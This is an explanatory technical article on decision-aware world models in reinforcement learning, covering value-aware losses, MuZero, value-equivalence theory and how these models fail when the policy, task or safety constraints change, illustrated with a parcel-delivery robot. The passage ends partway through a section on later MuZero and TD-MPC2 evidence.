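# How decision-aware world models fail when the policy, task or constraint changes

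## What is a decision-aware world model, and what can change around it?

A world model is a learned predictor that takes an agent's situation and a possible action and outputs what will probably happen next, often with an estimate of how good or harmful the result will be. A robot or a game-playing program can use one to compare many courses of action without carrying any of them out. The idea comes from control engineering and from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error on a reward signal and uses a learned model of its surroundings to reduce the number of trials it needs. The term is now also used for video generators and much else, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

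Zhu adds that a model only needs to reproduce the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. Many developers still train world models to predict everything in the data and consider the purpose later. Developers of a decision-aware model instead train it on how well it supports decisions for a particular policy or objective. This can save a lot of effort, but it also builds into the model a purpose that can change.

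### The basic terms, on one robot

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its *state* is whatever matters about the present moment: where it is, how much charge it has, which parcel it carries and who is nearby. Its *actions* include driving forward, turning and calling the lift. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives probabilities for several. At each step the robot receives a *reward*, which is a number, such as +10 for a delivery or −1 for a step on the way. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, where a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

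The *value function* of a policy π, written V^π(s), gives the return to expect from state *s* onward if the robot follows π. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right]$$

where *s′* is the next state. Putting a current guess of V into the right-hand side to get a better guess is a *Bellman update*. Suppose the robot calls the lift. Eight times in ten it reaches the right floor, a state worth 8; the other two times the lift is full and the robot ends up in a queue, a state worth 3. With a reward of −1 for the step and γ = 0.9, the update gives −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3) = 5.3. The robot does not have the 0.8 and the 0.2, of course. Supplying them is the world model's job.

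Rewards rarely cover everything the building's owner wants. A *cost* is a separate signal that marks harm, for example 1 whenever the robot passes within half a metre of a person, and a *constraint* limits that cost. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) sets out the usual formulation, in which the expected discounted sum of costs must stay at or below a threshold *d*. Other versions limit the chance of incurring any cost.

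### Fitting a model by likelihood

The standard way to train a world model is to make the observed transitions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat M(s'\mid s,a)\right]$$

Here D is the data and M̂ is the model. For the lift, the best fit assigns probability 0.8 to the right floor and 0.2 to the queue, because that is how often each happened in the data. The formula doesn't involve parcels, which many people see as its main appeal. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) states the usual hope that an agent with such a model can take on a new task by redefining the goal or the reward, without relearning how the world works.

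A model that predicts accurately can still lead to poor control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem and demonstrated it on cart-pole, a task in which a controller keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. They took a trained model with which the controller earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to the network's last layer (about 1% of its parameters) that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. Because they searched for this failure deliberately, the result shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. They also compared 1,000 ordinary cart-pole models and 2,400 models of a simulated runner. They found no clear trend linking likelihood to reward on data spread over the whole state space, but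 they did find one on data from expert runs alone. The likelihood loss averages over every transition in the data, whereas control may depend on a small error when the pole is about to tip.

### Three ways to train for the decision

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) collects 46 papers that propose remedies for objective mismatch. Some keep the likelihood loss but give more weight to data that resemble the current policy's behaviour. Others fit the model and the policy together as one inference problem. The families that depart furthest from plain prediction are value-aware losses, MuZero-style models and decision-focused models.

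Value-aware losses measure a model's errors by their effect on value. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) introduced the approach in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that fitting a full probabilistic model is more than is needed when the model is used only for planning. In its simplest form, the loss is the squared difference between the average value of the next state in reality and in the model. In the lift example, the real average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. If a model wrongly predicts that the lift always drops the robot in the post room, and the post room has a value of 7, the model's likelihood loss is infinite because it gives probability zero to both outcomes that really happen. Its value-aware loss is zero, and its Bellman update gives the correct answer, 5.3.

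The 2017 version guarded against the worst-case value function, which made it hard to optimise. The 2018 iterative version used the agent's latest value estimate instead. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) went back to ordinary prediction error but weighted each dimension of the state by how steeply the value changes along it. They give the example of a car, for which pedestrians at the roadside matter and clouds do not. A value-aware model is not penalised for errors in anything that leaves the value unchanged. When they shrank the model for a simulated hopping robot, performance quickly deteriorated under the likelihood loss but stayed stable under the weighted loss.

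MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), uses a network that compresses observations into an internal summary, called a latent state, and updates it once for each imagined action. At every imagined step, the network predicts only the immediate reward, the value, and the policy, meaning the move to play. Training compares the rewards with those observed, the values with returns from games that MuZero itself played, and the policy with the recommendation of MuZero's own look-ahead search. All three targets therefore come from one agent trying to maximize one score. The loss has no term for reconstructing the board or screen, or for matching the true state of the game. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had them, at Go, chess and shogi, and it set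 a new record on 57 Atari games.

Decision-focused models go further and remove the separate model loss. The planner becomes a differentiable computation, which makes it possible to calculate how a small change in the model's parameters would change the plan and, through it, the real outcome. Training then adjusts the parameters to improve that outcome. Wei and colleagues trace early attempts, on small problems, to 2013 and 2017, and describe several later systems. One from 2020 runs a trajectory optimiser inside the policy and tunes the model on the policy's expected return in the real environment. It matched Dreamer, a popular latent world model, on two simulated tasks with about a tenth of the experience. Another, Optimal Model Design (2022), scores value estimates against real samples instead of scoring the return itself. These objectives don't reward a correct next state, or even a correct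 value for a state that the planner never uses. Two quite different models of the building can produce the same best route, and this kind of training does not favour the accurate one.

These ideas remain in use, usually in combination. The TD-MPC controllers, the first of which appeared in 2022, learn to predict reward and value, and a consistency term trains the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the actual next observation. Latyshev and colleagues built SPOWL, their 2025 safety-oriented system, on the second version, TD-MPC2, and added predictions of immediate and long-run cost. Like MuZero, SPOWL never reconstructs the observation.

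### Four things that can change

The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that tailoring a model too closely to the current policy's data is tolerable while the problem stays the same, but becomes critical to fix once the environment changes. Wei and colleagues found that most work on decision-aware training had focused on single tasks. The delivery robot's policy, task or constraints can change even if the building doesn't.

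Suppose the robot's owner installs a new policy that leaves the queue at once and takes a ramp, which raises the value of the queue from 3 to 6. The lift behaves as before, but the real average is now 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, while the imaginary trip to the post room still yields 7. The new policy also sends the robot up ramps that the *behaviour policy*, which collected the training data, may hardly have used.

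The reward can also change, for example if the robot must look for open windows at night. A likelihood-trained model can in principle carry over if its state includes windows, because we can compute the new reward from its predictions. A MuZero-style model predicts the old reward, and its training never required its latent state to support any other.

Safety rules can change too. Changing the threshold *d* keeps the same cost signal, but a new rule about wet floors adds a signal, and a model that predicts only near-miss costs has no output for it. The owner may also add a *shield* (many papers call it a safety filter), which replaces a proposed action when the model predicts that it would lead to a violation. A shield needs good predictions for the actions that a careful policy avoids. Because it overrides some of the robot's choices, adding one also changes the policy.

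The last thing that can change is the model's job. Instead of steering the robot, it might score a plan that another controller proposes, or rank two candidate policies before either runs in the building. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, list six uses for a world model and argue that each makes different demands. Evaluating policies requires correct rankings and well-calibrated values. For policy improvement, the main concern is *model exploitation*, in which the optimiser moves toward regions where the model is too optimistic and so prefers a policy that does worse in reality. They find in their survey that recent work on video-based world models often makes strong claims about usefulness based on realistic pictures, which they regard as another case of objective mismatch. A decision-aware model can also be misleading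 when used to check plans. Wei and colleagues describe an agent whose model made goals look closer than they were, which helped the agent learn when rewards were rare but would give the wrong distance to anyone checking a delivery plan.

### Errors from the loss and errors from coverage

When a model fails after one of these changes, the fault may lie in what the training loss asked it to keep, or in what the data never showed. A bound that Wei and colleagues reproduce from the reinforcement-learning literature separates the two fairly cleanly. Write J_M(π) for the real expected return of a policy π and J_M̂(π) for the return the model predicts. Then

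$$\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The quantity ε_M̂ measures how far the model's predictions diverge from reality on the behaviour policy's data, and ε_π how far π departs from the behaviour policy. Better training can shrink the first term. The second does not contain the model at all, so no choice of loss can touch it. (With γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is more use as a map than as a number.) The post-room model has an infinite ε_M̂, because it rules out what really happens, and the bound therefore promises nothing about it, even though its Bellman update was perfect for the original policy. Why that can happen is the subject of the theorems on value equivalence.

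Coverage errors are the more familiar kind. An agent learning one task collects data mostly along its routes to the goal. If the robot has never been to the loading dock, neither a likelihood loss nor a value-aware loss can teach its model how the dock's ramp behaves. When Lambert and colleagues trained cart-pole models only on data from the controller's own runs, the error on a grid covering the whole state space grew rapidly.

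No amount of training data removes errors caused by the loss. Suppose the robot has crossed thousands of wet and dry floors and delivered its parcels equally well on both. A value-aware loss does not penalize the model for treating the two as the same, so when the wet-floor rule is introduced, the model lacks the distinction even though its training data contained it. Limited capacity makes such omissions matter more, because a small network has to leave something out and the loss determines what.

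In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that the MuZero loss and the iterative value-aware loss, as normally computed from samples, can favour an incorrect model when the model is stochastic, even if the data cover everything. This happens because the losses contain an extra term equal to the variance of the model's value predictions. In the lift example, comparing one sampled prediction with one real outcome gives the true model an expected loss of 8 and the post-room model an expected loss of 4, so training would choose the post-room model. Subtracting an estimate of the variance, which takes at least two samples from the model, corrects the loss for training the model. It does not fully correct the training of MuZero's value function, which uses the same loss, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend a separate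 loss for the value function.

In principle, a developer can tell the two kinds of error apart by changing the loss while keeping the data, then keeping the loss and adding data from the states the new use will visit. In practice, each kind can make the other worse. A value function assigns values even to states no one has visited, and these values are often meaningless. Voelcker and colleagues (2022) reported that a value-aware loss can push a model's predictions into these unexplored states because the values there happen to match the value of the actual next state. When the value estimates later change, the errors become very large. Either more data or a loss that keeps predictions near observed states would have helped.

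## Why can a model be exact for one use and wrong for another?

The post-room model of the lift gives zero probability to both outcomes that can occur when the robot calls the lift, yet its Bellman update is exactly right. The update uses the model's prediction only to compute an average over next states, and many different predictions give the same average. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) built a definition on this fact in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and used it to work out how many wrong models satisfy a training objective.

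### Equivalence for stated policies and functions

Take a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱. A function here is any rule that assigns a number to each state, and value functions are the usual example. A model is *value equivalent* to the real environment with respect to Π and 𝒱 if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and all } v\in\mathcal V$$

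The right-hand side is the Bellman update of *v* under π in the real environment, and the left-hand side is the same calculation in the model.

At the lift, the post-room model passes this test for one policy (call the lift) and one function (8 for the right floor, 3 for the queue, 7 for the post room). This doesn't guarantee that it will pass for any other policy or function. It fails if we add a second function, such as the values under the policy that leaves the queue for the ramp.

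Each pairing of a policy in Π with a function in 𝒱 adds one equation per state that a model must satisfy. Enlarging Π or 𝒱 can therefore rule out models but cannot admit new ones. The true model satisfies every equation, so it is never ruled out, although a small neural network may be unable to represent it.

If 𝒱 and Π keep growing, only the true model is left. Suppose 𝒱 contains the function that is 0 everywhere, and Π contains a policy that takes action *a* in state *s*. The update at *s* is then the reward *r*(*s*,*a*), so an equivalent model must have the right reward. Now add the function that is 1 in a single state *s′* and 0 elsewhere. Its update at *s* is *r*(*s*,*a*) + γ*p*(*s′*|*s*,*a*), so the model must also have the right probability of moving from *s* to *s′*. Repeating this for every state and action determines all the rewards and transition probabilities.

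### How fast the class shrinks

Grimm and colleagues also put a number on the shrinking. Suppose the reward is known and the environment has |S| states and |A| actions. For each pair of a state and an action, a transition model lists a probability for every possible next state. These probabilities sum to 1, so an unrestricted model has (|S| − 1)|S||A| free parameters. With *m* policies and *k* functions, the number of parameters that can still vary is at most

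$$|S|\,\bigl(|S||A| - mk\bigr)$$

The functions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and the policies' action probabilities must be linearly independent in every state. So the number of policies *m* cannot exceed the number of actions |A|, and the number of functions *k* cannot exceed the number of states |S|.

With 10 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted model has 9 × 10 × 4 = 360 free parameters. Four policies and 5 functions leave at most 10 × (40 − 20) = 200. Four policies and 10 functions leave none, and the model must be the true one. A single policy with all 10 functions still leaves up to 300, because no equation concerns the actions that this policy doesn't take. (The bound is slightly loose, since it ignores the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Counting that as well, 4 policies and 5 functions leave 160 parameters, provided no combination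 of the 5 functions is constant.)

In an environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted model has almost 4 million free parameters, but training it on one policy and one value function gives only 1,000 equations to constrain them. A neural network has much less freedom because its architecture ties many of these parameters together, but those ties don't come from the training objective.

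### Functions that cost nothing

Some new functions rule out no additional models. Because averages are linear, a model that gives the right average for *v*₁ and for *v*₂ also gives the right average for 2*v*₁ − *v*₂. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is value equivalent for a set of functions, it is also value equivalent for all their linear combinations, called the *span* of the set. The same holds for policies that combine the covered policies' action probabilities state by state. Four policies that each always take a different one of the four actions therefore cover every possible policy.

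The result holds only if the model's reward is exact, which the proposition doesn't state. Suppose a model of the lift gives the step a reward of 0 instead of −1 and compensates with a next-state average of 5.89 instead of 7. Its update is 0.9 × 5.89 = 5.3, which is correct. If the function is doubled, the true update is −1 + 0.9 × 14 = 11.6, but the model's is 10.6.

The span result gives anyone who wants to reuse a model an exact test, which is whether the new task's value functions lie in the span of those the model was built for. If the owner doubles all the robot's rewards, every value function doubles, and the old model's transitions work as well as before. They also still work if the owner adds a constant bonus per step, because the bonus adds the same amount to every state's value and probabilities sum to 1. The value functions for a reward for finding open windows probably lie outside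 the span. Grimm and colleagues show that if an agent can only represent values as weighted sums of fixed features, a model that is value equivalent for those features performs as well as a perfect one for that agent.

### Every policy, but one reward

Choosing the functions is awkward in practice, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, found a way to avoid it. Applying a policy's Bellman update again and again converges to that policy's value function, whatever function it started from. So they compare only the end points. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

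$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi$$

A model can be used for planning if it has the right value for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), because the best policy in the model is then also the best in the environment. If another deterministic policy did better in the environment, the model would rank it higher too, since it has both values right. This guarantee can fail if the model is wrong about even one deterministic policy. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and recommend something worse. A model that is right about every deterministic policy can also be wrong about other policies. In a three-state example, one such model gives the wrong value for a policy that chooses between two actions at random.

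Many different models can satisfy proper value equivalence, even when it must hold for every policy. The argument that determined each transition probability used a function equal to 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. Proper value equivalence tests the model under each policy only on that policy's own value function, and all of these functions come from the same fixed reward. There may be no policy whose value function is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere.

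Grimm and colleagues illustrated this in Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares where a move succeeds 80% of the time and one corner gives a reward. They trained models on a sample of 100,000 policies and inspected one of the models, chosen at random. Its simulated trajectories were full of diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. These errors balance out in the values, but they would matter a great deal to someone using the model to check whether the agent will clip a corner.

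Developers can't enforce the condition for all policies, since Four Rooms alone has 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic ones. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero's loss involves many policies and functions, and that this might explain its strength. Their 2021 derivation, which simplifies the algorithm and assumes that value errors are smooth, shows only that minimising MuZero's loss also minimises a bound on the proper value equivalence error for *one* policy, the agent's own. They then added a second loss that covers stored past policies and compared the two versions on 57 Atari games. The addition gave a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.044), with large differences between games. The Road Runner score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000, while the Amidar score fell from 6,600 to 4,200.

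### More policies or more rewards

More policies can't always make up for having only one reward. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent's policy, rewards and *action values* (the expected return after each possible action) determine a unique model of the environment. They prove that for any number of states from four up, there are environments where no single reward is enough, even with exact action values for every policy and every discount factor. With at least as many rewards as states, almost any choice of rewards determines the transition probabilities, even under one policy.

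Randomness makes the problem much harder. If the environment is deterministic and the model has to predict a single next state, almost any single reward is enough to identify the correct one, because it gives every state a different value. The exceptions are rewards that give several states the same value. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, every square three steps from the exit has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729 for an agent that takes the shortest path. A model can send the agent to the wrong one of these squares without changing any value.

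Knowing which outcomes are possible also helps. If an action has at most *N* possible next states and the modeller knows which ones, *N* − 1 rewards are enough to determine their probabilities in almost every case. The lift has two real outcomes, worth 8 and 3. A model limited to these two must give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to reach the average of 7. The post-room model is possible only because the objective doesn't exclude the post room.

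Theorems of this kind show which wrong models an objective permits, but training may still find a good one. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions, then extracted the model implied by its action values. The action values had a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three new goals, including one about joint speed, which the original rewards never mentioned. This is encouraging for reuse, but the arm is deterministic, which is the favourable case in the theory. In grid worlds, near-perfect recovery required 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

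### Features that value ignores

One of the 2021 propositions has direct consequences for safety rules. It applies when the state has two parts, *x* and *y*, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on *x*. For the robot, *x* might be its position, charge and parcel, and *y* whether the floor ahead is wet. A model with the right rewards and the right dynamics for *x* is then proper value equivalent even if *y* always jumps to a fixed value, such as "dry", because every policy in Π has the same value in the model as in reality. The same is true if floors in the model are always wet or change at random.

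The condition must hold for every policy in Π, and a policy that turns back at wet floors usually has a value that depends on wetness. The proposition therefore mostly applies to sets of policies that treat wet and dry floors alike, as the robot's policies are likely to do before anyone cares about wet floors. As long as wetness affects neither the rewards nor the robot's movement, the always-dry model also leads to the right plan for the original task.

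Then the owner forbids driving on wet floors. If three corridors in ten are wet, a robot that picks one without looking breaks the rule 30% of the time, but the model that treats every corridor as dry predicts 0%.

### A worked example: short and long

One small example can illustrate the different kinds of failure. Suppose the robot has two routes back to its dock, "short" and "long". The trip ends on arrival, so an action's value is the expected reward at the end.

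A robot's action "short" leads to X (reward 10) or Y (reward 0) with equal probability. In X the robot arrives early because it squeezed through a crowded doorway, and in Y it arrives late. The model predicts that "short" always leads to Z, an ordinary arrival with reward 5. The true value of "short" is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as the model's value, so the model is exact for the original task.

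Now suppose squeezing through the doorway means hitting someone, so X is a collision with a cost of 1. The true expected cost of "short" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The model never predicts X, so the expected cost under the model is 0. With a limit of *d* = 0.1, "short" satisfies the constraint under the model, but its true expected cost is five times the limit.

This time only the reward differs from the original setting. The owner now prefers late arrivals, when the corridors are empty, so the reward is 10 at Y and 0 at X and Z. The true value of "short" is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, but the model's value is 0.

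The span result predicts both errors. The original reward is (10, 0, 5) for X, Y and Z. Adding a constant introduces no error, so the model remains exact for every function whose value at Z is halfway between its values at X and Y. A new reward of (0, 10, 5) would have been harmless because the true value and the model's value would both be 5. The cost (1, 0, 0) and the new reward (0, 10, 0) don't meet this condition. The error for each is the distance between its value at Z and the halfway point, which is 0.5 for the cost and 5 for the reward.

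These two errors come from the loss. More data from the short route would not correct them, because a value-equivalence loss would still compare 5 with 5. The uncorrected, sample-based version would even give the wrong model a lower loss, for the reason Voelcker and colleagues gave. A likelihood loss would have penalised the model heavily, since Z never appears in the data.

The model can also fail when the reward stays the same and only the owner's attitude to risk changes. Suppose there is a third action, "wait", that gives a reward of 4 for certain. An owner who cares about the average prefers "short", which averages 5. An owner who cares about the average of the worst half of outcomes should prefer "wait", because the worst half of outcomes from "short" averages 0. The model predicts a reward of 5 every time for "short", so it recommends "short" to both owners. *Distributional Model Equivalence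 for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) proves that proper value equivalence guarantees correct planning only for objectives that depend on the expected return alone.

Their remedy is to match the whole distribution of returns for every policy, which is enough for any measure of risk. This is intractable in full, so they also give a practical version in which the developer chooses the risk measures in advance. Even the full version wouldn't reveal the collision, because a model that replaced X with a harmless state W, also worth 10, would have the right distribution of returns and still predict a cost of 0.

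Action "long" actually gives −20, perhaps because the robot gets stuck on a broken ramp. Suppose the trained policy, which always takes "short", also collected all the data. Then no recorded trip contains "long", and the value-equivalence condition covers only that policy, so the model may predict any number for "long". If it predicts 6, more than it predicts for "short", a planner that searches the model will choose the broken ramp. This is a case of model exploitation.

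This error comes from gaps in the training data, and a likelihood-trained model would make it too, as it would for the loading dock the robot never visited. The table summarises the whole example, assuming the likelihood-trained model is large enough to fit its data and can recognise a collision in its predicted states.

| Question | Truth | Value-equivalent model | Likelihood-trained model | Source of the error |
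|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of "short", original reward | 5 | 5 | 5 | none |
| Cost of "short" if X is a collision | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | loss |
| Value of "short" if only Y pays | 5 | 0 | 5 | loss |
| Value of "long", original reward | −20 | 5, or anything | anything | coverage |

The label on the last row depends on the data. If another policy had occasionally tried "long", a likelihood-trained model would have learned about the broken ramp, but a loss that tests only the policy "always short" would still not have penalized errors about it. The error would then come from the loss, and adding the policy "always long" to Π would fix it.

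The likelihood column also depends on the model being large enough. Grimm and colleagues (2020) prove that when a model has too few parameters, maximum likelihood can miss a version that is exactly value-equivalent. Their proof uses a model with one parameter per state, the probability of staying put, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other states. Suppose the true probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Maximum likelihood gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which is exact for staying put but wrong for reaching state 2. If the task depends only on the chance of reaching state 2, the best choice is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which is exact for that task but badly wrong about staying put. In experiments with limited capacity, the value-equivalent models generally led to better policies on the task they were trained for.

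### Coverage that is thin but not absent

A model can get an action wrong even when the data include that action. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) analysed models that learn a latent state and predict the next one from the current latent state and the action. These models are trained only on prediction error, with no reward or value in the loss. Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured how much the action still varies in the data once the state is known, using its variance in the direction where it varies least.

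In a simplified version with one action dimension, suppose the policy's action in each state is a fixed number plus noise with variance 0.01, and the model's error equals the gap between the action and that fixed number. The average squared error on the training data is then 0.01, which is easy to overlook. For an action one full unit away from the policy's usual choice, the squared error is 1, a hundred times as large. Zhang and colleagues prove that such amplification can occur and that it scales inversely with the smallest variance. Their simulations, which use four ways of turning the latent state into observations, agree with the theory.

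The proof assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, so the exact scaling may not carry over to a robot in an office. The limiting case of zero action variance does not depend on these assumptions. If a well-trained policy always takes the same action in the same place, even very long records of its behavior contain no direct evidence about what any other action would have done there.

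## What happens when the policy changes?

An agent's policy changes continually during training, so saved copies of it from different points are a convenient way to test how well a world model predicts the results of unfamiliar policies. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) ran this test on MuZero. They expected its model to be unreliable for policies that had never collected any of its training data, and wanted to know how much this would limit planning.

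### Evaluating policies in MuZero's model

They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, though the figure of 20 is uncertain because an appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. All three environments were deterministic. The agents used MuZero's original loss, without the self-supervised losses that some later versions add.

To test the model separately from MuZero's value network, they counted only rewards. Take a state and a sequence of *h* actions. The real value of the sequence is the discounted sum of the rewards *r* that it earns, and the model's value is the same sum with its predicted rewards *u*. The *value prediction error* is the gap between the two:

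$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;-\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_{t+k}\;\right|$$

Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. If a sequence of ten pushes lets the pole fall after six steps, its real value is about 6. A model that predicts the pole will stay up gives about 10, so the error is about 4. For a whole policy, the error is the absolute value of the average difference over the sequences the policy would produce, so an overestimate on one sequence can cancel an underestimate on another.

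The behaviour policy should be the easiest to evaluate, since it collects the training data. He and colleagues tested horizons up to the number of steps MuZero imagines during training, which was 10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. In all three environments, errors were close to zero at short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. Learned models of every kind accumulate errors this way, but the growth still means that MuZero's model isn't fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy, the only policy covered by the bound Grimm and colleagues derived.

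Next they took every possible action sequence of length 8 in Cart Pole and length 4 in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions, which gives 2⁸ = 256 sequences per state. They ranked the sequences in each state by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them, then averaged the errors at each rank. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because a well-trained policy concentrates on fewer sequences.

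No sensible policy would choose many of those sequences, so they also ran a test with realistic policies. They took models and policies from different training steps of the same agent and measured each model's error when evaluating each policy. Each model's error was smallest for the policy from its own training step. (Errors aren't comparable between models, because each model was tested on the states that the agent was visiting at that model's training step.) On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because a five-step horizon is too short for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. When they extended the horizon to 50 steps, the errors became much larger and the mismatch more pronounced.

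Early models' errors on later policies matter most for planning, because later policies are usually better. A planner will only move to a better policy if the model assigns it a higher value than the current one. If the model gets that value wrong, a deeper search won't help.

### Search with and without the policy prior

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures one simulation at a time. At each point in the tree, the search tries the action with the highest score:

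$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the action's estimated value so far, *N* is the number of times the search has tried each action in latent state *z*, and *c* is about 1.25. The term π_θ is the *policy prior*, a network's estimate, before any search, of how likely each action is to be chosen. The prior gives a bonus to high-probability actions that the search has rarely tried.

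Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from some Cart Pole state without ever pushing left. If the prior gives each push a probability of 0.5, the bonus for pushing left is 1.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.25. If the prior gives pushing left a probability of 0.01, the bonus is only 0.125, and the search will not try it unless its estimated value is already competitive.

He and colleagues compared MuZero's prior with a uniform one that gives every action the same probability, which they call free search. They ran each prior in the learned model and with the real environment's rules. They also replaced the value network, which MuZero normally uses to estimate what happens after the last imagined step, with random play inside the model.

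| Environment | Free search in the learned model | Search with the prior in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent after some training, but far below free search with the real rules | Beat the prior alone, but by much less than search with the real rules |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the prior alone, but by much less than search with the real rules |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the prior alone |

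In normal play, which uses the value network, search beat the prior in all three environments throughout training. This advantage disappeared in Breakout without the value network, which suggests that much of it came from that network.

With a perfect model, a good prior mainly saves time, and a uniform prior catches up as the number of simulations grows. With the learned model, the gap between the two priors didn't close quickly, which suggests that the good prior was doing more than saving time. MuZero trains its prior to match how often the search tried each action, and it picks its real moves from those same counts. The prior therefore approximates the policy that collects the data, and a search that follows it stays mostly on action sequences for which the model is accurate. He and colleagues checked this on Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. With MuZero's prior, the search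 stayed closer to the prior's choices, and its simulated trajectories had smaller value errors than with the uniform prior.

Some of MuZero's reliability comes from how it searches its model. A developer who searches the trained model with a different policy, or with none, loses that reliability. MuZero can work within this restriction because it collects new data after each improvement and trains the model on them. He et al. speculate that the model may mainly help by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, since planning with it improves the policy only to a limited extent.

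### Is the loss or the coverage to blame?

This study doesn't show whether the loss or poor data coverage caused the errors, because it has no likelihood-trained model for comparison. Poor coverage would produce this pattern because sequences that the policy rarely chooses are rare in the data. The loss would produce it too, because its value targets come only from the agent's own policy. Limited capacity may also have contributed. The Cart Pole models summarised each state in only eight numbers, and a small network may fit common sequences at the expense of rare ones.

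Voelcker and colleagues showed that sampled value-aware losses can favour a wrong model when the model is stochastic. This can be ruled out as a cause here because MuZero's model and all three environments are deterministic.

To separate the remaining causes, we would need to train a model of the same size on the same data to predict the next observation, then repeat the evaluation across the grid of models and policies. If that model made similar errors on later policies, the decision-aware loss would not be the main problem. He et al. suggest that observation-prediction losses might generalise better when data are scarce because they give a richer training signal, but they left this for future work.

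The experiment in which free search failed was a severe test of the model alone, and is weaker evidence of how MuZero plays. In Lunar Lander, the search planned 128 steps ahead, but training had unrolled the model for only 10. Even when the search followed MuZero's prior, it evaluated the end of every imagined sequence by random play, which is very unlike the behaviour policy.

### Later evidence from MuZero and TD-MPC2

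Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a MuZero model on each of five games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a network that decodes latent states back into pictures of the board or screen. They then compared states from each agent's most recent games with states from its first games, when it had a very different policy. The decoded pictures were worse for the early states, and the model's prediction errors were generally larger. In the Atari games, the model's imagined trajectories drifted away from the real ones once they ran past the five steps used in training. The board-game models held up better. (The decoder's loss also trained the latent states, so a pure MuZero model might have done worse.)

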